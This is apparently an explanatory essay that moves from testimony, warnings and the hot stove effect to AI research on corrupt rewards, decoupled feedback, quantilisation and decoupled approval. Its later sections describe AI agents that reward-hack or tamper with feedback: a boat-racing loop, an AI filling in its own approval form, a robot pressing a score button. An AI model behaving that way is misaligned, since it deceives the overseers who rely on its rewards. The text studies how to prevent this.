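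A patient may also come to use the happiness scale differently. A 6.5 from someone who now counts a day without nausea as a good day might not mean what 6.5 means to a healthy student. The two figures aren't directly comparable, even though neither person is lying or mistaken.

Memory causes a different problem. Lambert's *Pleasure by Proxy* reports Gilbert's view that a surrogate's experience must be recent, because people are bad at remembering how happy they were but good at saying how happy they are now. People also tend to recall unusual occasions, so if the companion last ate durian twenty years ago, he may be remembering the best one he ever had. On this view, the ideal surrogate is someone who is still having the experience. But if the experience changes people's judgement, it is most likely to have changed that person's.

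### When the experience has changed the judge

Bloom quotes an example from Paul's book in which a vegetarian neighbour who practised Buddhism is bitten against her will and now loves being a vampire. In a summary of the book, Paul (2019) suggests that the bite itself may have twisted the vampires' psychology.

If the bite makes everyone love being a vampire, the neighbour's praise for her new life is excellent evidence that you would be pleased with the bite afterwards. But she is like someone who craves an addictive drug, so her praise is no evidence that this life is good by her old standards, or that the change would serve what you care about now.

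Bloom's vampire thinks that future approval is what matters, since people's preferences change all the time and it would be silly to refuse a course that would make you love jazz merely because you don't like it now. The narrator accepts this for tastes but not for morals. He thinks that drinking people's blood is wrong, so he has reason not to become someone who thinks it is fine. This seems right, because learning to like jazz would give him a new pleasure without changing his other aims, whereas the bite would make him do something he now has good reason to avoid.

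Many real changes lie between the two. Richard Pettigrew proposes that people first use others' experience to estimate how their own preferences would change, and then take a weighted average of what they value at different times. Suppose a man now values life with a child at −2 compared with life without one, but expects to value it at +6 after becoming a father. If he counts his present and future preferences equally, the result is +2 and he should have the child. If he gives his present preferences four fifths of the weight, the result is −0.4 and he shouldn't. Other parents can help him estimate the +6, but he can't learn from them which weights to use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that the method treats a person's future selves like other people, and that it assumes values from before and after a deep change can be measured on one scale.

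A hearer can avoid some of these problems by asking a changed judge for facts instead of a verdict. If a vampire truthfully tells her that he drinks blood and hasn't seen his brother since he was bitten, she can judge those facts by her own standards. She still won't know what the life feels like, but she will have learned more than if he had only told her it was wonderful.

### Taking moral and aesthetic verdicts on trust

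Someone who says "you would enjoy this" is predicting the hearer's reaction, but someone who says "this is wrong" or "this is beautiful" seems to be making a claim about the thing itself. A hearer who knows that her reactions match the speaker's may therefore still not know whether he is right.

Pessimists about moral testimony mainly argue that a hearer who takes a moral verdict on trust lacks understanding. Suppose an elder tells the forager that it is wrong to pick the last mushrooms in a patch. She believes him and stops, but she can't say why it is wrong or work out whether the same goes for the last berries on a bush. Similarly, someone who calls a painting beautiful after only reading about it can't point to anything in it that makes it beautiful. Richard Wollheim gave the name "acquaintance principle" to the view that judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience.

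Another person is sometimes better placed to judge. A hungry forager is likely to find excuses for taking the last mushrooms, while an elder who has already eaten may see more clearly that others will go without. If the forager insisted on working it out for herself, those others might suffer for her mistake. A critic who has spent years looking at paintings may also notice qualities that a newcomer would miss even when standing in front of the same work.

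The first argument shows that trust doesn't give her everything she could want from a moral or aesthetic judgement, but not that the elder is likely to be wrong or that she should go on picking until she understands him. She can stop picking the mushrooms and ask him to explain on the way home.

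## Weighing warnings against one's own experience

Suppose the forager had already eaten the white mushroom fifty times without harm when her companion warned her about it. Another forager hears the same warning before her first bite, but eats the mushroom anyway, also fifty times without harm. The two now have the same evidence, so they should have the same opinion of the mushroom.

Under Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds, so the order in which the evidence arrives doesn't affect the result. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the mushroom is dangerous, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm per meal, and a 95% chance that it is harmless. The warning multiplies the odds of danger by 4.5, as before. Fifty safe meals are almost as likely with the dangerous kind as with the harmless kind, so they multiply the odds by 0.999^50, or about 0.95. The chance of danger is about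 19% after the warning alone and about 18% after both the warning and the meals, in either order, so the meals should hardly weaken the warning.

### Warned early or warned late

Real-world warnings seem to have less effect on people who have already taken the risk without harm. *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008) gives the example of cisapride, a stomach drug with about 5 million American users. In 1995 the US drug regulator ordered a prominent warning after 61 reported incidents, including four deaths. Use then fell by 17% among first-time users but rose by 2% among repeat users. Similarly, the longer people have owned a defective product, the less likely they are to respond to its recall.

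The repeat users may have had a good reason to carry on, since their experience could have been evidence about their own risk. Suppose that 1% of people have a 10% chance of harm each time they take a drug, and everyone else has none. The average risk per dose is 1 in 1,000, but someone who has taken fifty doses safely is almost certainly not one of the vulnerable 1%, and her risk from the next dose is about 1 in 190,000. People can take this inference too far, though. Barron and colleagues cite research suggesting that some people who haven't become pregnant after unprotected sex wrongly conclude that they are infertile.

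Barron and colleagues removed this complication by giving everyone the same risk. In their first study, 62 students chose 100 times between two unmarked buttons. One always paid $0.10, and the other paid $0.13 but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing them $15. Some students read a warning stating this chance before they began. The others read it after 50 choices, with a note that it had been true from the beginning. The gamble paid slightly more on average, but a cautious person could reasonably refuse it. Choosing it all 100 times would usually earn $3 more than the safe button, but carried a nearly 10% chance of at least one $15 loss.

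The last 50 choices are the relevant comparison, because by then everyone had both the warning and plenty of experience. In those choices, students who received the warning late took the gamble 19% more often than those who received it earlier. The paper's other figures suggest this means 19 percentage points. On its own, this is weak evidence, because a difference that large would arise by chance nearly one time in ten even if timing had no effect.

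The first study also had two flaws. Students who received the early warning chose the gamble less and so saw fewer of its good payoffs. So in the second study, everyone saw what both buttons paid each time. Barron and colleagues had left out the few students who lost the $15, who were more likely to have gambled a lot. In the third study, they revealed any such loss only at the end, so they could keep everyone in the analysis. The difference between early and late warnings remained and was statistically significant in both the second and third studies.

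| Study | Students | Main feature | Gamble chosen after an early warning | Gamble chosen after a late warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | Students saw only the payoff of the button they chose | 44% | About 63% |
| 2 | 67 | Students saw the payoffs of both buttons | 53% | 80% |
| 3 | 46 | Students learned of any $15 loss only at the end | 46% | 71% |
| 4 | 60 | Students only watched payoffs during the first half | 77% | Not significantly different |

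An early warning could reduce later gambling in two ways. People may give more weight to what they learn first, an effect called primacy. Or the warning may make their first choices safer, and they may then keep choosing the same way, which Barron and colleagues call inertia.

To separate primacy from inertia, Barron and colleagues took the last 50 choices of 166 students from the first three studies and estimated how strongly each student's previous five choices predicted the next one. Among students with the same recent choices, those who received the late warning were still about 7 percentage points more likely to gamble. This difference grew because each gamble made another more likely. Immediately after the late warning, the students' earlier habits accounted for about four fifths of the gap between the groups, but most of that effect had disappeared 25 choices later. Over the second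 half, primacy accounted for 70–90% of the gap, including the part that inertia had amplified. The method attributes to primacy any difference that the last five choices don't explain, so this estimate may include the effect of habits that take longer to form.

Barron and colleagues also considered whether students who had got used to 13 cents saw 10 cents as a loss. Standard models of that kind could produce a shift of at most about 10%, but explaining the results would have required a shift six to nine times larger.

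In the fourth study, students spent the first half only watching what the two buttons would have paid. When they began choosing for money, those who had received the warning at the start gambled about as much as those who had just received it. If the primacy effect arose only because people best remember what they hear first, it should have appeared here too. Barron and colleagues conclude that an early warning works best when people are starting to make decisions. With 60 students, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but even the early group gambled 77% of the time, far more than in the other studies.

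This suggests that the companion should warn the forager just before she picks her first mushroom rather than years earlier. If he has to warn her in advance, having her practise the decision may help. Barron and colleagues cite an experiment on sexual health in which teenage girls watched an interactive film and were repeatedly asked what they would do. The film reduced risky behaviour more than a book with the same information did. But films differ from books in many ways, so the practice may not explain the result.

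In the fifth study, fifty students read a full description of both buttons and then made one decision covering 100 plays. Only 28% of those who had to pick one button for all the plays chose the gamble, and those who could divide the plays gave it 24% of them. The early warning therefore moved people towards what they seem to want when fully informed. But someone who cares only about average earnings should always take the gamble, so the students who ignored the late warning weren't necessarily making a mistake.

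### Why safe experience makes rare harms seem rarer

In the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, students who read about a rare loss avoided it more often than those who learned about it by sampling. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap. People tend to act as if a rare event were more likely than it is when they read about it, and less likely than it is when they learn about it from experience.

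Small samples explain part of the gap. Most people who try something a few times never experience its rare harms, just as most foragers eat fifty meals without harm. Even when a harm is common enough for people to experience it, more of them see it too rarely than too often. If a harm occurs 10% of the time, people who try the activity 15 times will experience it 1.5 times on average, but about 55% of them will experience it once or never.

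Memory may widen the gap. Barron and colleagues cite evidence that people who learn from experience give extra weight to recent outcomes, which seldom include a rare harm. They also cite a survey in which people who had drunk alcohol rated the chance of a car accident from drinking lower than people who had never drunk did. The cause is unclear, because people who think drinking is safe may be more willing to drink.

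Neither explanation fully accounts for the button experiments. Everyone knew the exact chance of losing, and nobody in the analysis had seen the loss before choosing. Yet even students who were warned early took the gamble in 44–77% of their choices after experiencing its ordinary payoffs. People who had only read about those payoffs took it about a quarter of the time. The comparison is only suggestive, because some participants chose once and others fifty times. Barron and colleagues propose that people find gains they have experienced more striking than gains they have read about. If they are right, a forager can remember the figure of 1 in 1,000 and still be swayed by fifty good meals.

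### When a warning changes what experience teaches

A warning can also affect how people learn from later experience. Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009), in *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, had people choose repeatedly between options with different chances of success. They falsely told participants that one option had the highest, or the lowest, chance. Participants kept acting on what they had been told even though their own results contradicted it.

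This could happen in two ways. People might learn the true value of the option but let the instruction override it when they choose, or the instruction might distort the learning itself, so that results which agree with it count for more. The difference would matter to a forager who discovers that her companion has been lying. She could return to an accurate estimate of her own if his warning had only overridden it, but if the warning had distorted her learning, her estimate would be biased even though it came from mushrooms she had eaten herself.

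Doll and colleagues compared several mathematical models with people's choices, and a model in which instructions distort learning fit best. An ordinary trial-and-error learner changes its estimate Q after each try by α(r − Q), where r is 1 for a good result and 0 for a bad one, and α sets the speed of learning. The distorted model multiplies changes that agree with the instruction by a constant b, which is greater than 1, and divides changes that go against it by b.

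For example, suppose a mushroom gives a good meal 70% of the time, but the forager has heard that it is a bad one, and b is 2. Her estimate settles where its average rises and falls balance:

0.7(1 − Q)/2 = 0.3 × 2Q

This gives Q ≈ 0.37, but the true figure is 0.7. Eating the mushroom more often won't correct the estimate, because she will keep discounting the good meals.

The prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in following rules, appears to contribute to this bias. In *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, people who received weak electrical stimulation intended to increase activity in this region took longer to learn that their instructions were wrong. Adults seem more prone to the bias than children and teenagers, and it may last only when early results happen to support what people were told.

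Fear can also develop without first-hand experience. Olsson and Phelps (2004) compared three ways of learning to fear a picture of a face. Some people received mild electric shocks when they saw it, some watched another person receive them, and some were only told to expect between one and three shocks. All three groups then sweated more at the sight of that face, measured by how well their skin conducted electricity. When the face appeared too briefly for them to notice it, the response persisted in those who had been shocked or had watched, but not in those who had only been told. A verbal warning may therefore depend more on the hearer consciously recognising the danger. If so, someone who has watched a friend collapse after eating a white mushroom may recoil from another one before she has identified it, while someone who has only been warned may not.

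Brain scans fit this result reasonably well. *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* reports that instructions changed how the striatum and orbitofrontal cortex, two regions involved in judging value, learned from unpleasant outcomes. Instructions didn't have this effect on the amygdala, which is important for fear. Still, warnings and first-hand experience can reinforce each other. In an experiment by Field and Storksen-Coulson, a bad experience with an unfamiliar animal affected children aged six to eight more if they had already heard something threatening about the animal.

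### False warnings that nobody tests

If the forager obeys a warning, she may never have any experience to set against it. This is the hot stove effect again. Denrell and March (2001) named it, in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and would never again sit on a cold one. The usual explanation for why people and organisations avoid risk and resist change is that they dislike both. Denrell and March offer the alternative that a learner with no such dislike may still end up avoiding good options that once looked bad.

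Suppose an elder knows 40 kinds of mushroom, 20 that cause stomach ache and 20 that are harmless, and he is right about three quarters of each. He warns the camp about 15 harmful kinds and 5 harmless ones, and says that 15 harmless kinds and 5 harmful ones are safe. Everyone follows his advice. Within a year, people have fallen ill from the 5 harmful kinds he called safe, and the camp has stopped eating them. Nobody has tried the 5 harmless kinds he warned about, so the camp has discovered all of his mistaken reassurances but none of his false warnings.

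People in the camp might even draw the wrong lesson from his record. The only mistakes they know about are failures to warn, so they may ask him to be more cautious, and he will then give more false warnings that nobody tests.

This can happen even when hearers don't obey completely. Denrell extended the theory to learners who merely choose an option less often when they think it is worse. Say two mushrooms are both worth 5, but after one early impression of each, the forager rates one at 7 and the other at 3. She then has ten more meals, nine of the one she prefers and one of the other, and every meal is worth exactly 5. If she averages all her impressions, her estimate for the first falls to 5.2, but her estimate for the second rises only to 4.

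Sharing opinions may not solve the problem either, because others also avoid what they believe to be bad. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a collective hot stove effect in how a group comes to value something. If a camp judges a mushroom by reports from people who chose to eat it, an undeserved bad reputation will lead fewer people to eat it, and the camp will get fewer reports that could correct the mistake.

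One remedy is to show people what the option they avoided would have paid, as in the second button study, where the avoided option was a gamble. Students warned early still gambled less than those warned late, so seeing the missed payoffs didn't remove the warning's influence. The warning was true, so the study doesn't show how quickly the same information would correct a false one.

The forager may be able to see what happens to people in another village who already eat the mushroom. She could also test the elder instead of the mushroom, by showing him the same specimen on two different days. If he calls it deadly one day and edible on the other, she has reason to doubt his warnings. Testing the mushroom itself is safe only if the test would be harmless even if the warning were true, which rules out nibbling a corner if that amount could kill her.

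A proper test may take more effort than it is worth to any single forager. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a person who avoids a harmless mushroom all her life loses 100 units of benefit, and that there is an 81% chance the warning is false. A reliable and safe test is then worth up to 81 units to her. If it takes effort equivalent to 500 units, she won't do it, although it would be worth about 4,050 units to a camp of fifty people. The camp would do well to share the work or reward someone for doing it.

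Volunteers can also test a warning by taking the risk themselves, if they understand it and the possible harm isn't too grave. Testing new medicines depends on such volunteers, but a trial has to be very large to find a rare harm. Barron and colleagues suggest that, without vastly larger trials before approval, finding the rare side effects of the painkiller Vioxx may have required its early users, who had not knowingly volunteered to test whether it would harm their hearts.

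### Warnings that backfire

If the companion exaggerates the danger to make the forager listen, a few harmless meals may destroy her trust in him. Suppose he says that the mushroom makes people ill half the time, when the true figure is 1 in 1,000. She starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that he is right and a 50% chance that the mushroom is harmless. If she eats it five times and stays well, the chance that he is right falls to 3%. Had he told her the true figure, it would have fallen only to 49.9%. She overlooks a third possibility, which is that he may have exaggerated a real danger. Barron and colleagues always gave people the true probability, so their experiments don't measure how much influence a person loses by exaggerating.

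A warning might also make something more attractive by seeming to forbid it. According to reactance theory, people who feel someone is threatening their freedom want to reassert it, and one way is to take what they have been told to avoid. Bushman (1998), in *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption*, tested this on 360 students who believed they were evaluating cream cheese. A third saw labels giving the percentage of calories from fat, a third saw the same information with a warning from the US Surgeon General that fatty food increases the risk of heart disease, and the rest saw no label. The students rated how much they wanted to taste full-fat, reduced-fat and fat-free versions, then picked one to eat.

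Students who saw the warning wanted the full-fat cheese more than those who saw only the fat content, but the difference wasn't quite statistically significant. They wanted it about as much as students who saw no label. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that the warning created a desire for the cheese. It may only have cancelled the effect of learning how fatty the cheese was. Both labelled groups chose lower-fat cheeses to eat than the group without labels did, and hardly differed from each other.

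The warning therefore worked where it mattered most, though no better than plain information. Bushman thinks this may be because people already knew that fatty food was bad for them and could easily choose another cheese. In his earlier work with Stack, labels that only gave information about violent television programmes drew fewer viewers than warnings did, perhaps because viewers find it easier to believe that violence on screen affects only other people. Bushman didn't measure whether the students felt their freedom was under threat, since the question might have revealed the purpose of the experiment. The warning also added both an authority and a personal danger to the fat content, so the results can't show which of these additions people reacted to.

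Resistance may also depend on how much the hearer has to defend. Wood and Quinn, in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined the results of many experiments in which people learned that someone was about to try to change their minds. When the subject had immediate consequences for them, people tended to strengthen their existing views in advance. When it mattered less to them, they often moved towards the speaker's position before the speaker began, presumably to avoid feeling gullible later. These warnings were about persuasion rather than danger, but a forager who has served white mushrooms to her children for years might resist her companion's warning in a similar way.

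False alarms are another possible cause of distrust, although the evidence from tornadoes, tsunamis and laboratory games is mixed. Barron and colleagues' experiments don't show how people respond when an alarm doesn't sound, because the absence of a warning gave the students no information.

How much trust a source loses after a false warning also depends on whether people can find out that it was false. Villagers who evacuate for a tornado can see the next morning that none came, but avoiding a harmless mushroom gives them no evidence that it was safe to eat.

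## Designing a learner whose reports may be false in some places

An agent can detect a false report only by comparing it with other evidence. The house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower has no other evidence, because it can learn how good the shower is only by standing in it. Everitt and colleagues worked out how much a designer has to assume before such a robot can learn what its rooms are really worth. They found that hearing about one room while standing in another helps the robot a great deal.

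### A world with two rewards

Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, adds one ingredient to an ordinary decision process. Each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C determines what the agent sees there:

observed reward in s = Cₛ(R(s))

In the kitchen, where the sensor works, C leaves the reward unchanged. In the shower, C turns every reward into 1. The model also covers faults that don't involve sensors. In a boat-racing game, an agent got a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, although it lost every race. The score was corrupt in the lagoon because it no longer reflected what the designers wanted.

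The agent knows which worlds are possible but not which one it is in. Everitt and colleagues judge it by its worst-case regret across those worlds, measured in true reward.

### Mirror-image worlds

Suppose the robot's sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0.8 in the kitchen, and the designer hasn't ruled out any kind of corruption. The kitchen reading may be right and the shower really worth 0, or the shower may really be worth 1 and the kitchen only 0.2. The robot gets the same readings in both cases, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends a share x of its time in the shower, it loses 0.8x per step in the first case and 0.8(1 − x) in the second. These losses always add up to 0.8, so in at least one case the robot loses 0.4 or more, which is no better than choosing the room by coin toss.

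The general proof works the same way. For any world, we can build a mirror image by replacing each true reward r with 1 − r and adjusting the corruption so that the readings stay the same. If the agent collects G over t steps in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror image. Let M be the most that any policy could collect in the original and m the least. The agent's regret is then M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror image. These regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is at least (M − m)/2.

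Since M − m is the regret of the worst possible policy, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem. More experience doesn't help, because the two worlds always produce the same readings.

Most people would find a kitchen sensor that inverts rewards implausible, so the obvious response is to rule out some kinds of corruption. Everitt and colleagues reject the assumption that readings are never more than slightly wrong, because it fails in all their examples, where corrupt states look excellent but may be worth nothing.

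Another approach is to treat corruption as error that occurs at a known rate. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes work by Wang and colleagues on agents that use estimates of these rates to correct the rewards they see. Suppose an automatic checker passes 90% of good answers, 20% of bad ones, and 55% of an agent's answers overall. The share of the agent's answers that are good is then (0.55 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or 50%. This correction fails in the shower, where the sensor gives the highest score to good and bad alike, because both rates are 100% and the formula divides by zero.

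### Why seeking the true reward is not enough

Everitt and colleagues instead limit where corruption can occur. They assume that some states, perhaps including the robot's home laboratory, are safe, meaning the designers know in advance that all reward information there is true. They also assume that at most q of the other states, which they call risky, are corrupt. To make the task easier still, they let the agent move between any two states and stay in any state, and they assume that good states are common. For instance, at least half of the risky states must have a true reward of at least 0.5.

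Two kinds of agent can still fail almost completely under these assumptions. One maximises the observed reward, so it moves into the shower. The other treats its readings only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects, given its beliefs about which worlds are likely. Everitt and colleagues construct a set of worlds with n risky states in which both agents have a long-run worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per step. With ten risky states, that is 0.9 out of a maximum of 1.

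An example shows why. Ten rooms have readings from 0.1 to 1, and up to two of the readings may be false. Once the careful agent has visited every room, it has all the evidence it will ever get, and it settles in the room that its prior beliefs favour. Suppose this is the room that reads 1. The readings would have been the same if that room were worth 0.1 and the room that reads 0.1 were worth 1. In that case the agent gets 0.9 less at every step than it would in the best room, and it never finds out. If it had settled in another room, a different pair of false readings would have misled it. Safe rooms don't help, because visiting one teaches the agent only about that room.

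This is a worst case, and an agent with accurate beliefs about corruption may rarely meet it. By definition, no other policy does better on average than that agent's. The theorem matters when the agent's beliefs are wrong, because the readings can't correct them.

### Hearing about one state in another

In ordinary reinforcement learning every state is self-observing, meaning that the agent learns about a state's reward only from that state. It therefore gets no evidence against a corrupt state that reports too high a reward. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent in state s receives a report about the reward of a randomly chosen state s′, which may be different from s. The report is blank if s offers no information about s′. An observation graph has an arrow from each state to any state it provides information about. With decoupled feedback, arrows can connect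 different states, and several can lead to the same one.

Their smallest example has two states, say the shower and the kitchen. Each is worth 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt.

| | Reports heard in the shower | Reports heard in the kitchen | Possible true rewards (shower, kitchen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled feedback | Shower 0, kitchen 1 | Shower 0, kitchen 1 | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary feedback | Shower 0 | Kitchen 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

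With decoupled feedback, the robot gets the same account from both rooms. It knows that at most one room is corrupt, so the account must be true. With ordinary feedback, it can't check one room's reading against the other's, so it can rule out only the case in which both are wrong.

The robot was lucky that the rooms' reports matched. If the shower's report had given the shower a reward of 1 and the kitchen's had given it 0, the robot would have known that one of the rooms was corrupt but not which. A report from a third room would have shown which, because at most one of the three can be corrupt, so the other two must match.

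### When the true reward can be learned

The learnability theorem extends this to any number of states. It assumes that a corrupt state may misreport the reward of any state, while the others give only true reports or blanks. The agent can then learn every true reward if, for each state s′, at least one of these conditions holds:

- It can hear about s′ in a safe state.
- It can hear about s′ in more than 2q states, when at most q are corrupt.

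The proof has two cases. If the agent can hear about s′ in a safe state, that report is true by assumption. If it can't, take 2q + 1 states in which it can hear about s′. At most q of them give a false value, so at least q + 1 give the true value, which is therefore the majority. For example, if three rooms may be corrupt, the robot needs to hear about the shower in seven rooms. With only six, three matching false reports could tie with three true ones.

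The robot also has to collect the reports. It can do so because the theorem assumes that it can travel between any two states, and because each visit brings a report about a randomly chosen state. If it keeps moving, it will eventually hear every report that each room can give.

These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, as the two-room example shows. Everitt and colleagues note that slightly weaker conditions could be enough if the agent worked out which states are corrupt and left them out of later votes.

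Under the same conditions, the careful agent's average regret per step falls towards zero. To prove this, Everitt and colleagues compare it with a simpler agent that first learns the true rewards, then pursues them with a standard algorithm. The simpler agent's total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. If the careful agent kept losing a fixed amount per step in some world, its expected regret over all the worlds it considers possible would eventually exceed the simpler agent's. This can't happen, because the careful agent chooses its policy to minimize that expected regret.

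### How long learning might take

The theorem comes with a limit on the average time needed to learn all the rewards:

4D|A|^(2D)|S|³

Here |A| is the number of actions, |S| is the number of states, and D is the average number of steps on the best route between the two states that are furthest apart.

The limit is so high because the agent in the proof wanders at random. By Markov's inequality, an agent that follows the best route to a room for 2D steps gets there at least half the time. A random walker follows that route with probability at least 1/|A|^(2D), so its average wait for a visit is at most 4D|A|^(2D) steps. It needs |S| visits on average to hear about one particular state, and there are |S|² pairs of listening room and reported state.

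With D = 3, two actions and ten states, this comes to 12 × 64 × 1,000 = 768,000 steps. Doubling D to 6 raises it to about 98 million. A robot that already had a map and toured the ten rooms would need only about 1,500 steps when D is 3. The formula therefore shows that learning is possible, but is no use for estimating how long an efficient robot would take.

### Which kinds of report meet the conditions

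Everitt and colleagues use the theorem to compare four ways of teaching a machine what is good.

| What the machine learns from | Where it can learn about a given state | Does this meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own rewards | Only in that state | Only if nothing is corrupt |
| Watching a person act | In states a few steps away | Often not, because there may be too few of them |
| Stories | Wherever it can hear one | Yes, if it can hear them in enough places |
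| A supervisor's evaluations | In a safe place such as the laboratory | Yes, because one safe report is enough |

They conclude that stories and supervisors' evaluations can solve the problem under fairly realistic assumptions, while the other two methods probably can't alone. Learning from stories raises problems of its own, since a machine has to work out what a story implies about value. They expect a mixture of sources to be safest, and point out that people learn from a mixture too: pleasure and pain, watching others, stories, and what their parents say about situations.

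Everitt and colleagues use a counterexample to settle part of a dispute over whether machines that learn by watching are vulnerable to corruption. Some researchers thought these machines were immune, because they treat what they see as evidence about what a person wants and have no reason to falsify it. Others thought they were as vulnerable as any reward-seeking agent.

Suppose a robot and its owner move between a hall and a bathroom. The robot can decide where they go, or it can let the owner's choice affect the outcome. Whenever it does the latter in the bathroom, it sees the owner choose to stay, yet half the time they end up in the hall. One explanation is that the owner likes the bathroom, but attempts to stay there fail half the time. The other is that the owner prefers the hall and tries to leave, succeeding half the time, while the robot's faulty sensors mistake "leave" for "stay".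 Both explanations predict exactly what the robot sees. If it thinks working sensors are more likely than faulty ones, it will keep them both in the bathroom permanently.

Observing the owner in the hall can't correct this mistake, because the owner's choices there have no effect and so provide no evidence, which leaves only evidence from the bathroom itself. This example is much more contrived than the shower example, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that machines that learn by watching may be less vulnerable in practice.

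### One falsehood told everywhere

The theorem is stated in terms of the number of places, but reports heard in many places may all come from one source. Suppose that seven rooms each have a loudspeaker that gives a false report about the shower 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least four reports are false is about 0.3%. If all seven play a recording of the same elder, who is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that the majority is false is still 10%.

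This is technically consistent with the theorem, because if the recording is false, all seven rooms are corrupt, so q is at least seven and seven rooms aren't enough. But a designer who thinks of corruption as broken loudspeakers might set q at two or three, and the robot would be certain of something false. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that without their assumptions an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every state is corrupt in the same way. They consider these assumptions natural for faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the agent is, and suggest that a supervisor's misjudgements need different ones.

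The vote works just as well if the robot counts independent sources instead of rooms, provided that it has more than 2q sources and at most q are wrong. But two supervisors in different rooms may share a prejudice, just as two elders may share a teacher's mistake. Learned reward functions can share errors too. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a method that averages several of them to smooth out the errors peculiar to each, but averaging can do little about an error they all share.

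A safe state concentrates the risk further, because the robot believes a report it hears in the laboratory over any number of contrary reports. If the designers are wrong about the laboratory, one false report there is enough to mislead the robot.

True reports must also agree exactly, which is unrealistic for human judgements. Three honest supervisors might rate the shower at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, while two corrupt channels both report 1. A simple vote would choose 1. The middle report, 0.3, would be a better choice, because it always falls within the range of the honest reports as long as more than half of all reports are honest.

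The theorem also assumes that there are no traps, because the random walk in its proof goes everywhere, including down any cellar stairs. But the vote doesn't require the robot to visit the place that the reports describe. If the robot can hear about the stairs in 2q + 1 rooms that it can safely enter and leave, it can learn that the stairs are deadly without going near them. To do this, it must know which rooms are safe to visit before it starts collecting reports, and the theorem doesn't provide that knowledge.

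### Choosing at random among good options

For learners that can't get enough reports for a vote, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of choosing the state with the highest. If many rooms are good and only the shower's observed reward is corrupt, the robot will probably pick a room that is as good as it looks.

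With a suitable threshold, and under the same helpful assumptions as before, the regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.06, but if one in ten is corrupt, it is 0.53.

They tested the method on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and one, two or four others were worth 0.9. With four good tiles, an ordinary learner spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and earned an average true reward of 0.009. Agents that chose at random among tiles above a threshold averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one good tile, these agents averaged between 0.05 and 0.38. Results also varied widely between runs, because an agent that happens to choose the corrupt tile stays there.

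### When the agent causes the corruption

So far, we have treated corruption as a fixed property of places, but a capable agent might corrupt reports by its own actions. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) imagine an AI that governs a city and learns what people want from a web form. It discovers that it can fill in the form itself, and soon approves everything it does, including filling in the form.

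Reports about other situations make such a loop harder to sustain, but Everitt and Hutter doubt that they are always enough. An agent might accept low rewards for a while in order to feed its reward model false data until the model rates everything highly. One way to remove this motive is to have the agent judge its plans only by what the model has learned so far, but the agent then ignores corrections it can foresee. If it knows that people object to stealing but its reward model hasn't yet learned this, it may steal until somebody stops it.

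Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, look for a method that works even if the agent can influence every channel through which people give it feedback. In their method, a supervisor gives approval, a score for how good an action would be, counting its later effects. The agent therefore doesn't have to plan ahead and learns to choose the action with the highest approval at each step.

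Training a robot on a supervisor's approval doesn't by itself remove the incentive to tamper with the scores. Suppose the robot can either clean or press a button that adds 10 to the next score it receives. The supervisor scores cleaning at 1 and pressing the button at 0. If the robot gets a score for whatever it has just done, it receives 1 for cleaning and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press the button.

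One solution is for the agent to ask the supervisor about each action before carrying it out, but then somebody must always be available to answer. In decoupled approval, the agent instead draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks about the other, and learns only about the one it asked about.

Suppose the robot still chooses each action half the time. When it asks about cleaning, there is a 50% chance that it has just pressed the button, so the average score it sees is 1 + 5 = 6. When it asks about the button, the average is 0 + 5 = 5. Pressing the button raises both averages by 5, so cleaning keeps its true advantage of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds whenever tampering adds the same amount to the score regardless of what the agent has asked about.

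A faulty sensor that always shows 1 doesn't fit that assumption, but the method can still work. Suppose a robot in the hall can clean, which is worth 0.8, or step into the shower, which is worth 0 and makes the next score read 1 whatever the question. If it does each half the time, it sees an average score of 0.9 when it asks about cleaning and 0.5 when it asks about the shower. The difference shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4, but cleaning still scores higher. If the robot always stepped into the shower, the two scores would be identical and it would learn nothing from them.

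### How decoupled approval performed

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where the distance between two blocks represented the agent's score, so the agent could change its score by pushing the blocks. Its task was to gather small apples worth 1 each, then stand on a sensor to open a door and take a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. The researchers recorded tampering whenever the score the agent saw differed from the true score by more than 10.

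They tried two learning methods. Policy gradients adjust the probability of each action directly, while Q-learning estimates how good each action is.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learner with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
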